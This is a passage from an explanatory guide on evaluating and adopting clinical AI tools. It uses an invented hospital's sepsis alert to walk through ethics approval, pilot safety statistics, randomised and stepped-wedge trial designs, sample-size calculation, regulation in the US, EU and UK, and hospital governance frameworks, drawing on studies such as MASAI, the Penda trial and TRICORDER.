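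Before starting, the hospital has to decide whether the pilot is research, which normally needs ethics committee approval, or service improvement, which the hospital can usually approve itself. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The UK's Health Research Authority asks whether a project randomises participants, departs from accepted standards of care for any of them, or aims to produce findings that apply elsewhere.

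A hospital that introduces a proven alert on two wards to see whether its own staff can manage the workload is doing service improvement. It is doing research if it randomises patients or tries an unproven model to find out whether such models work. An intention to publish does not by itself make a project research, because hospitals also publish accounts of service improvements.

A pilot can be both quality improvement and research. Penda introduced its tool as quality improvement, but the researchers still obtained approval from an ethics committee and several government bodies. The committee decided that patients' general consent to the use of their data was enough because the study itself did not change their care. Clinicians gave written consent for a survey. The AMIE study was clearly research, with ethics approval, public registration and written consent from every patient.

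Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that sepsis alerts succeed or fail as quality improvement, and that hospitals should judge them by faster treatment, a manageable number of alerts and no increase in overtreatment. Those are good measures for a pilot. But calling the project quality improvement does not lower the risk to patients, and a team that wants to start quickly has a reason to prefer that label, so someone outside the team should decide whether it applies.

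Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, propose that ethics boards match their scrutiny of AI research to the stage of the work. They want the closest review when the tool's output starts to influence real decisions. At that point the board should check that staff can override the tool, that people know AI is involved, and that the study has thresholds for suspending it and a plan for switching the tool off. At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the approach. Most of the evidence for it is favourable feedback from reviewers, which doesn't show that it protects patients better.

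The hypothetical hospital applies for ethics approval because it built its own model, nobody has shown that the model helps patients, and the results will shape a trial. A hospital that decided it didn't need approval would still need the same supervision and stopping rules.

### What 300 patients can show

The pilot runs until 300 patients have had an alert, which takes a little over five months. All its results are invented. Of the 300 patients, 67 have sepsis and ten of those die, about the number the hospital would expect without the alert. Patients with sepsis often die, so the number of deaths can't show whether the alert harmed anyone. An independent doctor reviews each case and finds no serious harm that the alert probably caused.

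Seeing no serious harm in 300 patients does not prove that the alert is safe. If the true rate of serious harm were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 patients would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore rule out rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit after no events in *n* patients is about 3 divided by *n*. For the 100 AMIE conversations without a safety stop, that limit is about 3%.

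A serious harm rate of 1% would be alarming. Across the whole hospital, the alert would fire for up to 3,650 patients a year, so about 36 would suffer serious harm while the alert prevented four or five deaths. Lowering the upper limit on this rate to 0.1% would require 3,000 patients with no serious harm.

The rule also assumes that the tool stayed the same and that somebody would have noticed every harm. The team logged changes to the tool, and only the last 135 patients had the final version, so the limit for that version is about 2%. The calculation leaves out harm that nobody notices, such as a slower response to another patient while a nurse deals with a false alarm.

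The hospital had also fixed its progression criteria before the pilot.

| Criterion | Green | Amber | Red | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered within half an hour (final version) | 60% or more | 40% to 59% | Under 40% | 62% (84 of 135): green |
| Median nurse time per alert | Up to 20 minutes | 21 to 30 minutes | Over 30 minutes | 20 minutes: green |
| Patients with sepsis whose antibiotic time is on record | 95% or more | 85% to 94% | Under 85% | 96% (64 of 67): green |
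| Wrongly flagged patients given unnecessary antibiotics | Up to 5% | Over 5%, up to 10% | Over 10% | 4% (10 of 233): green |

All the results are green, but the first is close to the amber threshold. With 135 alerts, the 95% confidence interval for prompt responses runs from 54% to 70%, so the true rate could be amber. The independent committee recommends a comparative trial, provided the team freezes the current version and checks the response rate every month. It also makes serious harm and unnecessary antibiotics safety outcomes of the trial, which will include enough patients to estimate both more precisely.

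## Testing whether the tool improves care

The pilot showed that nurses on two wards could manage the sepsis alert. It couldn't show whether the alert helped patients, because nobody knows how the same patients would have done without it. To estimate that, the hospital needs a comparison group, which SALIENT leaves until stage V. The best way to form the groups depends mainly on whether staff can use the tool for one patient and then treat the next without applying what they learned from it.

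| Design | When it fits | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | The tool acts on one patient's data and teaches staff little | Staff use what they have learned on control patients |
| Randomise clinicians, wards or practices | The tool changes how people work | A small number of groups may differ by chance |
| Stepped-wedge rollout, in random order | Every ward will get the tool, but not at once | Other changes during the same months |
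| Before-and-after comparison | The tool went live everywhere on one day | Other changes, including in who gets the diagnosis |
| Hybrid study, which adds measures of uptake to any of these | Staff may not use the tool | Users and non-users differ in other ways |

### Randomising patients

Randomly assigning who gets the tool should make the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women in breast screening to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other group, software scored the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read those with the highest score and one read the rest.

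Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

The researchers wanted to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, so they ran a non-inferiority trial. They would accept the AI if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the usual one. The AI passed narrowly, with a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

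In the trial reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening, so it also rises if they find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The extra cancers were mostly small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes as a sign of genuine benefit.

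A ward alert is harder to test this way. Nurses who have answered 50 alerts may start to recognise the signs that trigger them, and check control patients sooner. This helps the control patients but shrinks the difference between the groups, so the alert looks less useful than it is. Trial researchers call this contamination. Clinicians in Penda Health's 2025 pilot learned from their language model in this way. The opposite bias can occur if nurses don't know whose alerts are off, because they may take silence as reassurance and neglect control patients.

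In 2017, Shimabukuro and colleagues ran an early randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert in two San Francisco intensive care units. Of 75 control patients, 16 died (21%), compared with six of 67 (9%) whose care teams received the alert. That would be an extraordinary effect for an alert, and 142 patients are far too few to establish it. With one more death in the alert group, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made the alert.

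### Randomising clinicians or wards

The usual remedy for contamination is to randomise clusters of patients, so that everyone treated by the same clinician or ward is in the same arm of the trial. Penda did this in the trial that followed its pilot. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 clinical officers who had the AI Consult tool with 51 who did not. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

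The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harms such as a missed diagnosis. The assistants who phoned patients on days 3 and 14 did not know who had used the tool, and neither did the family doctors who judged each reported failure.

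Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because clinicians with and without the tool were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another, 585 of 675 saw one without it. Such imbalances are much more likely when researchers randomise 103 clinicians than when they randomise thousands of patients.

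Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so the tool had less to correct. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the control group.

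The process of care did improve, as experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan highly when the clinician had the tool. Korom and colleagues had also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the earlier Penda study. But in the trial, clinicians fully followed only about 20% of the 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful gains in clinical reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure.

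### Staggered rollouts and before-and-after studies

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and the wards switch to it in random order. The invented hospital, which has about ten wards, could switch two wards every two months. This design suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce the tool, or whose staff would refuse to leave some wards without it throughout the trial. However, most of the data without the tool come from the early months and most of the data with it from the late ones, so a mild flu season at the end would look like a benefit of the tool unless the analysis allowed for it.

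The SCREEN trial tested a simple rule-based sepsis alert, which did not use machine learning, in this way on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert. This is probably the best evidence that alerting ward staff to sepsis can save lives. A hospital with an AI model could reasonably ask whether it does better than such a rule, as well as better than no alert.

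Before-and-after studies are cheaper, and much of the evidence on AI sepsis alerts comes from them. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes one by Boussina and colleagues in an emergency department where a deep-learning model alerted nurses. Deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers compared this with an estimate of what would have happened without the alert, based on the mix of patients, the season and the existing trend. Such an estimate cannot account for unrecorded changes, such as extra training in sepsis.

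An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. In the invented hospital, 150 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die each year, or 15%. Suppose the alert led doctors to diagnose another 200 mild cases, and five of those patients died, as they would have without the alert. The death rate would fall to 12.9% even though the alert had saved no lives.

Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of TREWS, an American sepsis alert, drew on more than 590,000 patient visits at several hospitals. Among patients with an alert, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician acted on it within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats this as evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because every patient in it had an alert and it only compares prompt responses with slow ones.

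*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that clinicians probably respond faster when patients are obviously ill and when shifts are well staffed. Good staffing would make the alert look better than it is, while obvious illness would probably make it look worse, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

Some randomised evidence supports the claim that sepsis alerts speed up treatment, but it doesn't establish how many deaths they prevent. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, of which only three measured the effects of an alert in use. One of the three was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it.

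### Measuring uptake as well as outcomes

A trial can find no benefit because the tool doesn't work or because clinicians didn't use it. To tell which, researchers can run a process evaluation alongside the outcome study to examine how the tool was delivered, in what context, and through what mechanism it might affect care. A study that measures both the tool's effect and its uptake is called a hybrid study.

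TRICORDER, a British trial, tested an AI stethoscope in general practice. The device records heart sounds and an electrical signal for 15 seconds, and its algorithms flag possible heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 practices, of which 96 received the stethoscopes and training and 109 continued as usual. Over 12 months, the practices with the device detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), which was not a statistically significant difference.

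The TRICORDER protocol had planned surveys of clinicians as well as the collection of patient outcomes, and the researchers also counted how often doctors used the device. Together these data show where the intervention broke down:

- On delivery, the practices with stethoscopes had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations. Even if every examination was of a different person, the device reached under 2% of them. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*.
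- On context, the device added steps to an already busy appointment and connected poorly with the electronic record.
- On mechanism, the device's flags led to some diagnoses, but two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it.

Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that doctors detected heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the device as in those they did not. But the doctors chose whom to examine, presumably people with symptoms such as breathlessness, who are more likely to have heart failure anyway. The process evaluation explains why the device made no difference overall, but it does not prove that the device would have helped if every doctor had used it.

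Low use has undermined other trials. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, researchers gave kidney doctors a model that predicted whether a transplant would fail within a year, hoping it would prompt conversations about treatment options. Only one doctor reported using the model often, and the researchers found no effect on the number of conversations or on any other outcome over 12 months.

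A study of uptake can be even more useful before a trial, when the team can still change the tool. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined an earlier version of Penda's tool, which worked only when the clinician pressed a button. Over eight months in 2024, use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Interviews showed that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so it could not help them when they were confident but wrong. Clinicians rated only 31% of the tool's responses, though 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Obong’o and colleagues recommended looking for alternatives to the button, and the version in the 2025 trial checked the record automatically.

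### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI add

SPIRIT is the reporting guideline for trial protocols, and CONSORT is the one for trial results. Their 2020 extensions for AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, add 15 and 14 items respectively. Researchers must state which version of the software they used, how they selected its input data and how they dealt with poor-quality data. They must also describe the skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of the software's errors.

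These details help a hospital judge whether a result applies to its own tool. Because Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, readers can find out that AI Consult ran on the May 2025 release of the GPT-4o language model and can obtain the full instructions Penda gave it. A clinic using a different model, or the same model with different instructions, would have a different intervention.

A public protocol also makes it harder to switch outcomes after seeing the data. The TRICORDER protocol named detection of heart failure as a main outcome, and the trial report gave that result first even though it was disappointing. Without the protocol, a less careful team could have led with the doubled detection rate among patients whom doctors examined with the device.

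### What reviews of randomised trials find

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classified 40 (74%) as positive. Nine found no difference, four had mixed results and one favoured the control group. Chatbots and similar tools that interact directly with people had the most consistent benefits. Image and signal recognition usually improved diagnostic accuracy. Results varied across the 15 trials of prediction and decision support, a category that includes sepsis alerts, depending on how well the tool fitted the workflow.

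There are several reasons to be cautious about the 74% figure. Ceccarelli and colleagues classified each trial's result partly by the trial team's own interpretation. Twelve of the trials compared the AI with a waiting list or no intervention, which is easier to beat than good usual care. Every trial counts equally, although the smallest had 20 participants. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so nobody had replicated any of the results. The newest trials date from 2025, so the final MASAI results, TRICORDER and the Penda trial are not included.

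Other reviews of trials report widely different results. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials (81%). *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* found no significant improvement in the main outcome in 31 of 64 trials (48%), and only six reported whether staff had adopted the tool. The reviews chose their trials differently, so a single success rate for clinical AI would mean little.

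It matters which outcomes a study measures. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, an October 2026 review, covered ten studies of AI. Some showed better detection of disease, but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit.

### Should every tool have a randomised trial?

People who want a strict rule can point to TRICORDER. All three of its algorithms had regulatory approval, and detection was higher among patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope. A health service relying on those facts would have bought the stethoscopes for every practice, and only the randomised comparison showed that this would probably have achieved nothing. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alert before anybody had tested its effect on deaths, and a hospital that uses the alert on every ward no longer has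 a control group for such a test.

The opposing argument is that AI tools change faster than trials finish. MASAI, which tested version 1.7 of the software, enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published final results in January 2026. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer language models are likely to reason better. Joshi and colleagues warn that even adaptive trials, which researchers modify in planned ways as results arrive, may not keep up.

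Trials can also be too big to run. After the Penda trial began, two outside academics calculated that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events as rare as deaths and hospital admissions. The trial's researchers decided not to extend it. *From bedside to bench* sensibly recommends evaluating prediction tools as complex interventions, but a team that understands how an alert reaches a nurse may still not know whether it saves lives.

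Trials of clinical AI can be fast, which weakens the argument about speed. Much of the delay in MASAI came from waiting two years for interval cancers to appear, which would take as long with any software. Penda enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in under three months, and TRICORDER collected outcomes from routine NHS records instead of following up patients individually.

A new version also makes an old trial obsolete only if the software's accuracy limited the benefit. Version 2.1 of the mammography software gave the highest score to 44.5% of interval cancers, and version 1.7 to 45.0%, so the update did not help with the cancers that screening misses. A more accurate algorithm would not have persuaded family doctors to use the stethoscope. At Penda, the advice was already mostly good, and clinicians often did not follow it. The main lesson of all three trials still applies after the tested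 version is replaced.

Requiring a trial of every version of every tool would therefore be excessive. A tool that influences the treatment of serious illness should have at least one randomised trial of the whole service, including who receives the output and what they do about it. Later versions would need an accuracy check, and a new trial only if they changed how staff act. Software that drafts letters needs less testing. A hospital that can't equip all its wards at once can randomise the order in which they get the tool, which costs little and produces much better evidence than starting with the keenest ward.

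### A trial of the sepsis alert

The invented hospital most wants to know whether its alert prevents deaths. Suppose it plans a trial to detect a fall in mortality among patients with sepsis from 15% to 12%, close to the difference in the TREWS study. It chooses 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. It also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. If it randomised patients, the number it would need in each arm is:

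n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.15 − 0.12)² ≈ 2,030

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The formula assumes each patient's outcome is independent of the others'. But patients on the same ward share nurses and doctors, so their outcomes tend to be similar and each extra patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation in outcomes that lies between wards.

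If each ward has 100 patients with sepsis and the correlation is 0.01, the hospital must multiply the sample by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.01, or 1.99, which brings it to about 4,040 patients in each arm. Randomising wards still takes fewer patients than randomising individuals if contamination would hide more than about 30% of the alert's effect, because halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number needed.

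At 1,000 cases a year, the hospital would need about eight years to reach 8,080 patients, and the trial would still not give an answer. With ten wards, five in each arm, it can never provide more information than 500 independent patients per arm (5 ÷ 0.01), however long it runs. The trial therefore needs more wards, which means including more hospitals.

The hospital joins seven others of similar size. Each first tests the model silently and sets its own threshold. They leave out the two pilot wards, where nurses have already learned from the alerts, and randomise the other 78. All eight hospitals use the same frozen version of the model, apart from the local threshold. Doctors who don't know which wards have the alert decide who had sepsis, using vital signs and test results but not treatment orders, because the alert itself can prompt those orders.

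The target of 12% is optimistic, because the hospital's programme theory predicted a fall only to 14.5%. If that is the true effect, a trial of this size has only about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The hospitals therefore choose prompt antibiotics as the main outcome. They keep the planned size because a trial that large would still detect a large effect on deaths and allow them to measure uncommon harms.

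Recruitment takes just over a year. The results are invented, like the hospitals.

| Outcome in patients with sepsis | With alert | Without alert | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within three hours of onset | 66% | 58% | 8 points more (5 to 11 more) |
| Deaths | 14.5% | 15.0% | 0.5 points fewer (2.7 fewer to 1.7 more) |

The alert speeds up treatment. The trial rules out the three-point fall in deaths that the hospitals had hoped for, but it can't distinguish the predicted half-point fall from no effect or a small increase. If the half-point difference is real, the alert prevented about 20 deaths during the trial. It fired for about 15,000 patients over the same period, and the independent reviewers concluded that it had probably contributed to serious harm in four. About 470 of the patients it wrongly flagged (4%) received unnecessary antibiotics.

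## Deciding to adopt the tool and rolling it out

After the trial, the eight invented hospitals know that the sepsis alert gets antibiotics to patients sooner, that its effect on deaths is at most modest, and that it occasionally contributes to serious harm. They still have to decide whether and how to put it on every ward.

### Sale, approval and uptake

Three groups make separate decisions about a clinical AI tool, and each needs different evidence.

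| Decision | Who decides | What they need to know | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | A regulator, or a body it designates | Does the product do what the company states, safely enough for that use? | The company's own tests, often on past data |
| Use in a hospital | The hospital's managers and clinicians | Does it work with these patients, records and staff, at an acceptable cost? | Local tests, a silent trial, a pilot, and trials here or elsewhere |
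| Uptake | Each nurse or doctor | Is this alert worth acting on now? | Training and experience with earlier alerts |

eCARTv5 is an alert for deteriorating ward patients that the FDA cleared in June 2024. According to Innolitics' *K233253* (2024), a copy of the clearance record, the software scores adult patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Staff follow their hospital's own procedures and must not base treatment on the score alone. The clearance therefore relies on each hospital already having a procedure for who responds, how quickly and at what score.

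Doctors may also start using AI tools before regulators or hospitals approve them. In a 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey reported by JUCM, an urgent care journal, 81% of physicians used AI in their work, about twice the share in 2023. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot may be using a tool that neither a regulator nor the hospital has assessed for that purpose. In the British trial of AI stethoscopes, by contrast, the device had regulatory approval but doctors seldom used it.

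### The law in three places

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes US oversight as fragmented. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Other federal offices enforce rules on discrimination and privacy or certify electronic record systems, and more states are passing their own laws on AI in healthcare. Many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some fall outside federal regulation, so a US hospital can lawfully buy software that no regulator has examined.

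In the European Union, a company needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually also needs assessment by an independent "notified body". The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals, such as assigning trained people to oversee high-risk systems and keeping the systems' logs. For AI in medical devices, these duties were due to begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

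Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002 and accepts European CE marks alongside its own UKCA mark. The regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. When NHS organisations in England introduce health software, they must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, which requires them to name a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. Manufacturers have a parallel standard, so their paperwork doesn't replace the hospital's.

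### How Duke approves a tool

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has one of the best-documented approval procedures. It calls the programme Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, report that the programme began adding models in January 2021 and was managing 52 of them by the time they published. A tool passes through these steps:

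1. The team registers it. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* extends this duty to every electronic algorithm that may affect care, including formulas that experts agreed on without any machine learning.
2. The team develops the model and tests it on past data.
3. The model runs silently on live patients.
4. Clinicians use it on a limited scale while the team measures whether it is effective.
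5. Duke deploys it generally and keeps monitoring it.

The project has to pass a checkpoint between phases. *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, a Duke AI Health page, lists subcommittees for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Their chairs sit on the main committee with leaders from nursing and innovation.

Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for a fast-track version of the review, lists what a team must bring before live use. The list includes results on prospective data, a small review of patient records, an assessment of missing data, screenshots, training materials, a fact sheet for users, and a monitoring plan with criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool. Asking for withdrawal criteria at this point is sensible because the team has not yet spent long defending the tool. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) has the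 team return after deployment with a report on performance, clinical impact and adoption.

The form describes all this as "potential supportive evidence" and sets no pass marks, so the result depends on the committee's judgement. *AEGIS*, a paper from October 2026, proposes fixed numerical thresholds instead. Its software compares each version of a model with a minimum standard and with a fixed reference for earlier performance, then approves it, approves it conditionally, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. In a test on sepsis data, one version received only conditional approval because the data had drifted between sites. Fixed thresholds leave less room for discretion than a committee does, but they cover only what the software can measure, while a committee can also consider whether the night staff have time to respond.

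A committee that never refuses a tool adds little protection. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, an early account from the University of Wisconsin's health system, reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. The single refusal could mean that the committee was lenient, or that weak proposals dropped out before reaching it. Neither Duke's figures nor Wisconsin's show whether having a committee improved patient outcomes.

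For the sepsis alert, the invented hospital's committee should produce a short written authorisation. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists what such a document should contain, and most of the list applies here. The approved use is to prompt nurses to examine adults on general wards. The prohibited uses include using the alert on children's wards and ruling out sepsis because no alert appeared. The document also names the clinical owner, the data the alert depends on (chiefly the direct laboratory feed), the monitoring measures, the review dates and the procedure for changing the software.

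### What accreditors and professional bodies advise

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* summarises the guidance's main themes as risk-based management, multidisciplinary oversight, openness with patients and continuous monitoring. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance also counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events. A hospital that follows it would use the same system to record a wrong drug dose and an alert that failed to fire.

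The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) had already published checklists that match the hospital's two decisions, before a pilot and before a full rollout. Its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) has a checkpoint for readiness for real-world use, and CHAI has another for real-world impact and readiness for full deployment.

The toolkit from the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, lists eight steps, which begin with establishing executive accountability, include vendor evaluation, and end with supporting the organisation's readiness. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* describes the National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct, under which the oversight team should include ethicists and patient representatives as well as clinicians and data scientists.

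In October 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents, meaning software that carries out several steps by itself. An agent's mistake could harm a patient before a clinician can intervene (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The AMA says an agent needs evidence behind it before it takes on clinical functions, and has to keep performing well afterwards. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. They are also meant to guide liability and licensure (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review). At the end of the month, the AMA added another framework on how different parties should share responsibility for decisions and failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in where liability falls,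 so hospitals and software companies may divide it differently.

The AMA's questions are useful for the sepsis alert if somebody proposes letting the software act on its own. If it ordered a blood test whenever the alert fired, without waiting for a nurse, the trial would provide no evidence for this version, because a nurse was supposed to examine each flagged patient first. The hospital might allow the automatic test after a new pilot, since an unnecessary blood test does little harm, but still refuse to let the software prescribe antibiotics.

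All these bodies want hospitals to name who is accountable, but leave them to decide what result is good enough. Ko (2026) identifies another gap, between an institution's principles and the controls that staff encounter when they use a tool. For a predictive tool, Ko recommends turning the principles into a defined outcome and time horizon, a threshold, and a limit on the burden of alerts. The invented hospital set most of these before its silent trial.

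### Planning the rollout with NASSS, CFIR and RE-AIM

Approval doesn't bring about uptake, and hospitals can use three frameworks from implementation science to plan for it.

Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability) in 2017 to explain why so many health technologies fail after a promising start. A team using it rates seven areas as simple, complicated or complex: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who would use it, the organisation, the wider system of law and funding, and how all of these may change over time. The more areas that are complex, the less likely the tool is to become routine, so the team should simplify what it can before the launch.

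CFIR, the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, covers similar topics, with dozens of factors in five groups: the innovation, the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals involved and the implementation process. Teams often use it to write interview questions. The invented hospital could ask night nurses about staffing (inner setting) and whether they trust the score (individuals), then choose a remedy for each barrier they report.

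RE-AIM is for measuring the result. The hospital sets a target for each of its five headings before the rollout and checks them afterwards.

On NASSS, the technology in the stethoscope trial looks complicated because the device connected poorly with the electronic record. The organisation also looks complicated because doctors had to fit extra steps into a full appointment. CFIR interviews with a few practices might have revealed both problems before 96 practices received the device.

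Under the RE-AIM headings, only adoption looked good, since those practices accepted the device. Detection of heart failure (effectiveness) did not improve, the extra work hindered implementation, and most practices used the device rarely or not at all after a year (maintenance). Reach was under 2% of registered patients, but this figure is too harsh because the device was most useful for patients with symptoms such as breathlessness, a small share of those registered. A hospital has to choose the right denominator in advance, which for the sepsis alert is patients with sepsis on the wards where it is running. Sorting a known failure under headings is also much easier than predicting one, and a team that rates seven areas as "complicated" still has to decide which to fix.

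### Owners, training, integration and budget

Joyce and colleagues recommend two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work it affects and one who knows the technology. A bought product still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems appoint someone from their IT staff. If possible, nobody should serve on both the team that deploys the tool and the team that oversees it. In a small hospital, only a few people may understand the software, so the hospital may need to borrow a reviewer from a neighbouring one. All three authors work at Duke, one of them as director of its AI evaluation programme, so their advice understandably resembles Duke's practice.

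They also recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, listing its purpose, intended users and accountable owner. Without one, a hospital may not know that a routine update to its record system has switched on a new risk score.

Training for the sepsis alert is brief, as it was in the pilot, but about 500 nurses now need it instead of the staff of two wards. Agency nurses and new recruits need it too. The hospital could put the two most important facts, that most alerts are false and that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis, on the alert screen.

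Integration means making the tool work inside the systems staff already use. *DEPLOYR* describes how Stanford did this for models that predict laboratory results. When a clinician clicks a particular button in the patient's record, the software collects the current data, runs the model and can display the answer there. The researchers ran 12 models this way without showing clinicians the results. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) says that a new pathology tool has to work with the slide viewer, the image store and the laboratory's information system, and that the department needs a policy for cases where the pathologist and the software disagree.

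If each department pays for its own project, one of them will usually skip the silent trial to save money. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* proposes a central budget for feasibility work, silent trials and pilots, held by a body that can also end a project without permission from the department that started it. That body would also record failures, so that another department doesn't later propose the same unsuccessful product.

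### Buying a finished product

Most hospitals buy AI tools that the seller has already developed. The seller's evidence can replace some of the early work, but before rollout the hospital still needs to do the part that depends on its own patients and staff. Hospitals may be tempted to skip this step once the contract is signed.

| What the hospital needs to know | What the company can supply | What the hospital still has to do |
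|---|---|---|
| Does the model identify the right patients? | Results from other hospitals | Test it on its own recent patients, including subgroups |
| Does it read the data correctly? | A technical specification | Compare the inputs the model receives with the patient's record |
| Which score should trigger an alert? | A default threshold | Run it silently and choose a threshold the staff can manage |
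| Will staff respond? | Perhaps a study elsewhere | Pilot it on a few wards |
| Do patients benefit? | A randomised trial, if one exists | Check that its own care resembles the trial's, or randomise the order of the rollout |

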